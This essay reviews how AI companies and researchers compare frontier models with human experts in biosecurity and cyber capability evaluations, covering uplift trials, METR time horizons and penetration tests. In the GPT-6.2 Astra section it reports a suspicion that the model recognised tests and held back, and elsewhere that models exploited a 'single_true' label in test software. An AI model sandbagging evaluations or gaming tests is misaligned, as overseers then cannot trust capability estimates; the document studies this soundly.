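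Luca Righetti examined the evidence for this claim on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory were developing a study of real laboratory work, but OpenAI released o1-preview before the study was finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests in the meantime. Righetti argued that the tests would support OpenAI's claim if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and o1-preview clearly failed them.

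| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79% | Experts could use Google; unclear whether the model could |
| Tacit knowledge | 69.1% | None published | Unknown for experts |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 60% | Experts had DNA software; the model did not |

ProtocolQA is easier than troubleshooting a real experiment, so a clear failure would have given OpenAI good evidence that o1-preview couldn't do the harder task. But o1-preview did about as well as the experts. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have missed this. Its main graph showed 74.5% for a near-final version, and the report didn't mention the human score, which the makers of the test had published.

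OpenAI's o1-preview scored 69.1% on the tacit-knowledge test, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether that was a failure. Righetti suspected that it might match the experts, because difficult multiple-choice tests often contain flawed questions that keep even experts well below 100%. OpenAI published human scores that December. The median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus scored 80%, so o1-preview was about 12 points above the median expert and 11 points below the consensus.

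Cloning Scenarios was the only test with a clear shortfall, and FutureHouse's view that its experts could have tried harder suggests that the true gap was larger. However, FutureHouse designed the test for biologists doing new research. Righetti pointed out that some weapons don't involve this kind of work, so a model could fail the test and still help a novice.

The evaluators may also have missed o1-preview's best performance. The experts could break each problem into steps, while the model had to solve it in one go. It scored no higher than GPT-4o and about ten points lower than an older Claude model, which is odd for a model that was otherwise stronger. The test also probably had only 33 questions, since the public version has 33 and a score of 39.4% matches 13 out of 33. The standard error would then be about 8.5 points, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from 4 to 37 points, even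 if the experts' 60% were exact.

### What the tools changed

In its pilot study, the US AI Safety Institute gave the model software like the experts' but found no clear effect on the cloning problems. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of o1, the successor to o1-preview, in which the US team tried again more carefully. It gave o1 a programming environment with packages for handling DNA, read the logs of trial runs to find common errors, and adjusted the set-up. The tools brought o1 close to the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but again made little difference on the cloning problems.

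o1's score rose to match the experts' when the team took the model's most frequent answer over 20 attempts at each cloning problem. This favours o1 in a comparison of ability, because the experts' answers were not combined this way. It is still a reasonable measure of risk, because a novice needs no knowledge of biology to ask a question 20 times and take the most common answer.

These results show that the shortfall offered little protection, since three months later a slightly newer model could make it up with free software and repetition. They don't prove that OpenAI was wrong about o1-preview, which was a different model.

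One result was better for OpenAI. In the American team's tests, o1 seemed weaker than the experts on ProtocolQA, where Righetti had found o1-preview level with them. Part of the difference probably comes from how the team scored skipped questions. Only the experts had been allowed to skip, so the team gave them the credit that a random guess would have earned on each skipped question. This made the comparison fairer and raised the human score. But o1 was still only slightly behind the experts, and OpenAI's argument depended on the model clearly failing.

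The team also made some of the sequence questions open-ended, and most scores fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were nearly right, such as a length of 380 instead of 379. An error of that size would probably make little difference in a real experiment, so a low score on these questions is weak evidence that the model couldn't help someone.

Righetti concluded that the published tests didn't show whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI knew either. The later results support this view because they weaken OpenAI's evidence that o1-preview couldn't help a novice in the laboratory, but don't show that it could.

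### What would have changed the companies' minds

By the spring of 2025, models were beating experts on many of the published tests, but companies still said that most of those models were safe to release without stronger protections. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argued that companies seldom explained why such strong results indicated safety, or what result would have changed their minds.

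OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman found that o3 had nearly saturated one of OpenAI's four biology tests and had matched or beaten the experts on the other three, and asked why OpenAI thought o3 could not yet give novices that help. This slightly overstates o3's results, because it had not passed the scientists' consensus score on the open-ended ProtocolQA. OpenAI could have argued that a model must beat the consensus score before it is dangerous, but the company didn't say which human score mattered.

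Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company said specialists had probed the model freely, but it shared only the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether DeepMind thought Gemini was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

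Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it said remained below its thresholds of concern. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, but that doesn't show Sonnet lacked the dangerous capability, because both models could have had it. Anthropic had also said, when discussing an earlier model, that the practical biology questions it used as a test were saturated and could no longer rule out a capability. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on that test, without mentioning the earlier statement.

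One reader replied that very high thresholds are reasonable because these tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn from it, and weakness in those skills explains much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it isn't evidence that a model is safe. A company would still need a harder test that its model fails.

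Stein-Perlman was not sure that better reports would matter, because test results seemed unlikely to have much effect on what companies do. In at least one later case, they did have an effect. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), preliminary results led OpenAI in August 2026 to pause work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, before the company had decided how to classify the model.

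### Precaution in place of proof

OpenAI said it was following its 2025 approach to biology when it acted before it could rule out the Critical level. Adding safeguards as soon as tests no longer rule out a dangerous capability is sensible, because those tests can't confirm that the model has it. This also answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, since a company that has added protections no longer has to explain why a high score is harmless.

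OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, goes further in cybersecurity and classifies the model as Critical outright. The company could do this because a cyber test can be very close to the harmful task. When Astra finds an unknown flaw in real browser software and exploits it, it has done part of what the threshold describes, so it hardly matters how well human experts would have scored.

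Nobody can run the equivalent test in biology, so the biological classification still depends on indirect evidence. OpenAI's card says that Astra should "precautionarily" be treated as High in biology, and that studies of people doing laboratory work may change this conclusion.

### Expert scores in the 2026 classifications

OpenAI still uses expert scores to set its High thresholds in biology. Its four tests cover laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, because it thinks a lack of these skills is one of the main things holding novices back. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated, and in September it was considering retiring them. Eight weeks later, its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed all four.

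GPT-Rosalind-6 is a version of Astra for approved biology organisations. It has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but refuses fewer requests, so it is useful for checking what abilities Astra's refusals had hidden. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI scored each model on its most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63.3%, which rose to 90.0% when refusals counted as successes. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and 85.0% with refusals counted the same two ways.

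These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions for Astra, and to 47 and 51 for GPT-Rosalind-6. Since the two models have the same weights, the narrower range is probably the better estimate for both. The experts' consensus was right on 48 questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 would have matched it by correctly answering one of the four questions it refused, and beaten it by correctly answering two. So it's unclear whether the model knows more than the group of experts. Counting every refusal as a success is cautious, and it didn't affect the classification, because the scores on two other tests were clearly above their thresholds.

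Anthropic also continues to compare its models with virologists. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the virology test, against 22.1% for the experts, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model. In September, Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one.

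By November, OpenAI had made it easier to see which results matter for which decision. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of the High level, tests of the Critical level and "additional informational assessments". Stein-Perlman had criticised Anthropic for leaving readers to guess which tests its conclusions depended on.

### Thresholds for novel weapons

Comparing a model with the average PhD holder is nearly useless for the higher thresholds, which concern new weapons and help to experts. Most people with a PhD in virology could not design a new pathogen, so matching their score is little evidence that a model could. A score well below theirs would be reassuring, but the leading models no longer score that low. Evaluators need a standard that a dangerous model would meet and that current models might not.

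One solution is to compare models with better experts. Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies, has a biological design test that compares models with leading specialists. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview's average result was above the 75th percentile of the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology, and that it was the first model to nearly match the leading experts. This result is much closer to Anthropic's threshold than a lead over typical virologists, but it covers only one kind of task. Specialists also choose which problems to work on and notice when a result is wrong, and a team that had only the model would need it to do both.

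OpenAI's solution for the Critical level is to compare predictions with laboratory results. Its current set has four tests, one of which Dyno developed.

| What the model has to predict | Measure | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
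| How well viral proteins allow entry into cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host evolve | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the model put every variant in the right order, and R² is the share of the variation in the results that its predictions explain. Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The three tests added in 2026 use unpublished experiments, so the model can't have memorised their results.

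None of these four thresholds is a score that people achieved. OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and says setting them is difficult. The experts gave opinions about the right threshold, whereas the 19 scientists behind the ProtocolQA threshold took the test. Experts giving an opinion can consider how closely a task resembles the real danger, which a test score doesn't reflect. But outsiders can't check an opinion by repeating the test, and another 14 experts might have chosen quite different numbers.

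Ruling the capability out also depends on the test being easier than the harmful task. OpenAI argues that this is true of the human protein test. The model gets the results for about half of the mutations and has to predict the rest, which is much more limited than designing something new, so OpenAI thinks a low score may indicate limited capability. This reasoning is sound if a capable model could reach the threshold, but measurement noise might prevent that. If noise accounts for 30% of the variation in the laboratory results, even a perfect understanding of the protein would give an R² of only about 0.70. With 45% noise, it would give about 0.55, and a dangerous model would miss the threshold of 0.60.

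Two tests that OpenAI retired had other weaknesses. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It wasn't supposed to know that only one would, but some versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true". A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing, when the threshold was 30%. Astra still scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably didn't know less about proteins, so its score may reflect how it approached the task more than what it knew. In the other test, the model designed DNA sequences and a second AI system predicted how well they would work, so a model could improve its score by learning the second system's mistakes.

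### Conflicting results for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also used specialists as judges for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a version without biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that the model was weak at producing such ideas and struggled to combine known concepts in new ways. These prompts are suited to testing what a beginner could get from the model, but an expert who pushed it harder might have got more.

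A test by Sequitur Research gave a different impression. It measured how much the model could do alone in a simulated laboratory project that used harmless organisms and would take weeks in reality. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that Sequitur found large improvements, while OpenAI's own biology tests showed a slight decline at the High level and small progress at the Critical level. SecureBio found mixed changes and no clear jump in ability. OpenAI has no threshold for concern on Sequitur's test yet, so even a large improvement there can't change the model's classification by itself.

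Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, deliberately or not. If so, the low scores understate its ability and cannot rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, but this is only indirect evidence that it held back. A simpler explanation for the conflicting results is that running a laboratory project and inventing a new threat are different skills, and a model could have improved at the first without improving at the second. OpenAI kept the model at High in biology and began preparing for a future model to reach Critical, starting with four detailed scenarios of how the harm might happen.

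## Whether expert-level scores help novices in practice

OpenAI's High threshold and the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds concern how much a model helps people with little training. An expert baseline doesn't measure that help, because it compares the model with experts on questions that experts wrote, with the relevant details already picked out and put in technical language. For example, a novice whose cell culture has died has to work out what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and carry out a right one by hand.

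Suppose a novice describes a problem well enough 80% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 60% of the time, and the novice carries out right advice successfully half the time. The novice solves 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of problems. A model that always gave the right advice would raise this only to 40%. It also matters whether the novice can recognise bad advice, because a novice who misses it may spend a week following it instead of asking again.

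An uplift study measures the combined result directly. Researchers give one group of novices a model and the internet, and give a control group only the internet. Both groups have the same tasks, time limits and scoring, which avoids most of the mismatches that spoil comparisons between models and experts. If T is the share of the first group that succeeds and C is the share of the control group that succeeds, the uplift is the difference T − C or the ratio T/C. An uplift study doesn't need an expert baseline, but researchers can add one to see whether novices with a model reach an expert's level.

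### Novices taking written tests

Zhang and colleagues studied two groups of novices. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months on multiple-choice and written questions. Each alternated between using models and using only the internet, so that a few unusually able people would not skew the comparison. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer tasks at the computer, typically one each, either with or without models. Participants with models could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

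Four of the eight sets of tasks were SecureBio's tests of virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and World Class Biology. The other four were *ABC-Bench*, FutureHouse's LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and a long virology design exercise. Novices did better with models on every set except the virology design exercise.

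In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. They summarise the overall effect as 4.16 times greater accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, full test) |
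| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular biology | Below 25.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, molecular biology, experts stayed seven points ahead. But novices had at least three times as long per question, which weakens the claim that they beat experts on pathogens as well as in virology, and makes the experts' lead in molecular biology more convincing. The extra time doesn't affect the uplift from models, since novices had it whether or not they used them.

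The 5.5-point lead in virology could also easily be chance, though the 22.6-point uplift almost certainly isn't. The novices answered only 60 of the virology questions, with two people assigned to each. Depending on how those answers were split between the two conditions, the 27.7% score has a standard error of about four to six points, even before allowing for how few people took part.

### Why novices scored below the models they used

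On the virology test, novices who could ask o3 and several other models scored about 16 percentage points lower than o3 did alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* makes this gap look larger by comparing the novices' 28% with the 55% to 61% that the latest models, which the novices didn't have, scored alone in 2026.

A novice could have matched o3 by copying its answers, but most didn't just defer to the models. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the answers they were given, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When these participants said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense on a written test, where a wrong answer loses one point, but it is riskier in a laboratory,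 where following a wrong answer can waste days and materials.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence that a novice with a model outperforms the model alone. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. But they were assigned only 18 of the test's questions, and 27.8% would correspond to five correct answers out of 18. A few participants also found questions from the test posted in full online.

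### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, models began to outperform biology experts on written tests, but it was unclear whether they could help novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do (METR, 2026). That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities in synthetic biology, ran a randomised trial to find out. Luca Righetti, who criticised OpenAI's o1-preview tests, was one of the trial's senior authors.

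In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 77 novices to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They all received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, but no protocols or instruction in using the equipment. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the results.

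Three of the five tasks formed a core series that modelled the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, the tasks used harmless materials that didn't fit together into a single project. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid accurately | 78% | 82% |
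| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with models and five without managed to do. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

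The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. In the control group, 6.6% finished. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (a rise to about 12%), and it would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

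The completion rates also depended on a few capable people. Participants could try the virus task only after succeeding at the cell task. If success at the virus and DNA tasks were otherwise unrelated, about 0.12 × 0.18 = 2% of the control group and 0.18 × 0.16 = 3% of the group with models would have completed all three tasks. The actual rate was about three times as high in the control group and almost twice as high in the group with models, so the same people tended to succeed at both tasks. If chance had put two of them in the other group, the comparison would have looked quite different.

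### Signs of a smaller benefit

The other outcomes mostly favour the models slightly. In cell culture, the group with models led by about 13 points, and a one-sided test gave a probability of 0.059 that chance alone would produce a lead at least that large. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the lead was 17 points and the probability was 0.025. Hong and colleagues didn't adjust these tests for the number of tasks, so one result below 0.05 is only modest evidence. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

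After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive.

They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group in which more people complete the first step will often still be ahead at the fifth, even if models helped only at the start. But getting more people started is still useful, and some of them might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

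Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are probably easier to learn from a video than from text. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

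### The reanalysis of the DNA task

DNA assembly was the only task on which people with models succeeded less often than people without them. The task begins with a purely computational step, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them, so a model should have been especially useful. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly. This suggested that most of them had failed in the lab work.

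SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the practical step was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

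The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice who doesn't know what a correct design looks like is unlikely to catch such an error before the experiment fails. Some of the wrong advice came in response to poorly written prompts, which the models handled badly, so those failures can't be attributed to the novice or the model alone.

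Better advice might have helped more people in the trial assemble the DNA. As a rough estimate, if all 60 had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have assembled it, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right design may also have been better at laboratory work. Four of the original 12 completed the core sequence. If the same proportion of the 25 had done so, about eight people would have finished, compared with five in the control group. That difference would probably also have been too small for the trial to detect.

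The reanalysis weakens the common reading that novices failed in the trial because hands-on skill can't be learned from a chatbot. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only foundational skills. The cell culture results partly support them, since more than half of the control group learned the technique without a teacher or a model, though people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But practical skill was still a substantial obstacle, at least within eight weeks. Of the 29 people with a workable DNA design, 17 failed to assemble it, and fewer than one in five people in either group produced the virus.

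### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used models of roughly the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models' age therefore doesn't explain why novices gained a lot on written tests but little in the laboratory.

Low statistical power explains only part of the difference. Novices with models were right 5.4 times as often as those without on the virology test, and 4.0 times as often on the pathogen test. Both ratios are well above 2.62, the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval for completing the core tasks. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but its results make a benefit as large as those on the written tests unlikely. The laboratory group also had similar room to improve, since the success rate without models was 5.1% on the virology test and 6.6% for the core tasks.

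*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and what claims that supports. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured whether people could correctly answer questions someone had already formulated. Each answer counted separately, so bad advice on one question did no harm on the next. For Hong and colleagues' main outcome, people had to work out the questions themselves and get a long series of decisions and physical steps right, so one wrong choice of DNA could cancel out a lot of good advice.

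The control groups also had very different opportunities to learn. A novice with 90 minutes and a search engine can't learn much virology, but one with eight weeks can watch demonstrations and retry a technique after failing. In the virology design exercise in Zhang and colleagues' study, both groups received the key scientific paper, and novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison has flaws, including an instruction accidentally left out of one part, but it suggests that part of a model's value lies in finding information, so it adds less when people already have a good source.

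### What the studies can't show about newer models

As of December 2026, the models in both studies are old. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 17 points higher than o3 on the virology test. A novice with Astra might come close to its score by copying its answers, or do far worse by second-guessing them, and neither study can show which would happen.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task. In the invented example where the novice solves 24% of problems, better advice would raise the 60% figure, and a model that handles vague questions would make the 80% figure matter less. Neither would directly change the novice's 50% chance of carrying out the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably expect that future studies could find greater uplift, but they examined the advice and didn't test the newer models with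 new novices in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions and had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take longer. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The trial therefore doesn't give a clear upper or lower limit on what a real attacker could do, even with the models of 2025.

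Active Site intends to repeat the trial as models improve. The first trial took almost eight months from the opening session to publication, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models before the participants finished.

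## Expert baselines for long cyber and research tasks

Answering a virology question takes minutes, but attacking a company network or designing a piece of DNA takes hours, and the result either works or doesn't. Evaluators can measure how long experts take to finish such a task, score what they have produced after a fixed number of hours, or ask whether a professional would accept the result. These measures can lead to different conclusions about whether the model or the experts are better, as in this invented example.

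| Hours allowed | Model's average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 15 |
| 4 | 45 | 38 |
| 8 | 48 | 60 |

The model leads by 25 points at two hours, and the experts lead by 12 at eight. Comparing completion times doesn't settle which is better, because the result depends on what score counts as finished. The model reaches 45 first, after four hours, but only the experts reach 55 within eight hours.

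In 2024, METR found that AI agents outscored experts when time was short but fell behind when both had longer. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended problems in AI research, which 61 experts tackled in 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, split across several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time. Those models are long out of date, but any comparison at a single time budget can still mislead, because the result may be different at another.

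Scoring people two hours into an eight-hour attempt also underestimates what they can do in two hours. Someone with eight hours may spend the first two reading and planning, while someone with a two-hour deadline would hurry to submit a rough answer.

### How METR times its experts

METR now mostly measures models in units of human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks:

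P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, which implies that β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% chance on a task of about an hour and a half, and a 20% chance on a task of 40 hours.

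METR's human testers are mostly professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, leaving out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in two and four hours and two others give up, the task's length is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours. But if the two who gave up would each have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean for all four would be 6.7 hours. Leaving out the failures makes the task look shorter, so a model that completes it half the time gets a horizon of 2.8 hours instead of 6.7. This understates the model's ability, and evaluators could wrongly rule out a dangerous capability as a result.

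Experts take longer on unfamiliar tasks. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a piece of software's maintainers to fix the same problems. A model that completes a job in unfamiliar code may therefore have done ten hours of a contractor's work but only one hour of a maintainer's. The contractor is the better comparison for an outside attacker, and the maintainer for an insider.

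METR (2026) describes a later set of about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the time for others. If its estimates for long tasks were all twice the true length, the horizons of models that complete those tasks would be about double their true value. Horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so at that pace METR would date a capability seven months too early. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports growth of about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, and at that faster pace the same mistake would shift the date by only three and a half months. Overestimating every task by the same factor wouldn't affect the growth rate, but overestimating longer tasks by a larger factor would make progress look faster than it was.

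According to the same note, a time horizon should not be read as how long a model can work alone. A model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so an eight-hour horizon may mean far less than eight hours of running time. The uncertainty in horizon estimates was historically about a factor of two in each direction, and it has grown because few tasks are still hard enough for the best models. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that even its expanded task set was nearly saturated. Longer tasks would help, but each one needs people willing to spend days on it, so METR is likely to rely more on estimates of how long people take when it measures the strongest models.

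### When people fail too

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The threshold stays at 50% for long tasks, even though people also fail more often on them and an expert might complete only a third. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing the model's success rate with people's instead and finding the task length at which people overtake the model. METR plays down its data on human success rates because it thinks the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

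The comparison is extremely sensitive to those data. The post, also titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at more than 800,000 years. The estimate fell to 35.9 minutes under the assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks.

Such a swing is possible when the two success curves are nearly parallel. Let x be the number of times the task length has doubled from one minute, and suppose the log-odds of success are 3 − 0.50x for the model and 2 − 0.45x for people. The lines cross at x = 1/0.05 = 20, a task length of about two years. If people's log-odds fall by 0.40 per doubling instead of 0.45, the lines cross at x = 10, or 17 hours. A modest change in how hard people tried can therefore move the crossing point from years to hours. The author's forecast of when models would reach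 human level moved only from early to late 2026.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR prefers tasks that software can mark as passed or failed, because thousands of attempts can then be scored by the same rule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that software can't score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests.

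Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap appears inside AI companies. Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's results predict. At 80% success, the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to use time horizons to measure how much of a researcher's job a model can do. The gap matters less for some kinds of cyber risk, because an attack on a computer system either works or fails, much like a METR task, and the attacker's code doesn't have to satisfy a reviewer.

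### Professional hackers as a yardstick

AISI tests models on attacks against simulated company networks and describes each attack's difficulty by estimating how long an expert would need. In a March 2026 paper, it estimated 14 hours for one 32-step attack. In April, when a model first completed the whole attack, AISI's estimate was 20 hours. Describing the result as 20 hours of expert work therefore overstates its precision.

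The March paper also shows that counting steps can overstate how much of a task a model has done. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole task, or 43%. The remaining ten steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step.

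In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested people directly instead of estimating their performance. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, found nine genuine weaknesses and outscored nine of the ten professionals. Existing agent systems such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals. Testing only those systems would have put the professionals ahead, so the software around the model affected the result as much as the choice of experts could have.

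ARTEMIS and the professionals worked on the same network, so they faced the same task, but their scores still depend on what the evaluators value. Lin and colleagues gave more points for findings that were technically complex or serious. About one in five of ARTEMIS's reports was a false alarm, a higher rate than the professionals had. False alarms waste the time of a company that uses ARTEMIS to test its defences, but an attacker may not mind them as long as they don't alert anyone.

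Agents and experts also differ in cost, a mismatch that hardly arises on written tests. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional, so $600 would buy 33 hours of the agent's time or ten of the professional's. ARTEMIS can also investigate several machines at once, which one person can't do. Which of them does better can therefore depend on whether they are given equal elapsed time, equal hours of work or equal budgets. For a company defending a network, elapsed time may matter most, because an attack that takes an hour leaves less time to respond than one that takes a week. Cost may matter more to a criminal group choosing between an agent and a hired hacker.

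### The experts who scored nothing

On long biology tasks, a median expert baseline can sound stronger than it is. *ABC-Bench* reports that every model it tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and SecureBio says the same of GPT-5.5. The experts had experience in molecular biology and at least two years of experience with Python, and they spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks. Yet they averaged only 33% on designing DNA fragments, 22% on evading DNA screening and 20% on programming a laboratory robot.

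The published results nearly determine how each of the 12 experts did on fragment design. A model that scored 75% beat seven of them, and one that scored 76% beat 11. A model with a perfect score still beat only 11, so one expert must also have had a perfect score, and four must have scored about 75%. Those five scores add up to 4, which divided by 12 experts already gives the group's average of 33%, so the other seven must have scored roughly zero. The median expert was one of those seven, so a model could beat the median by getting almost anything right.

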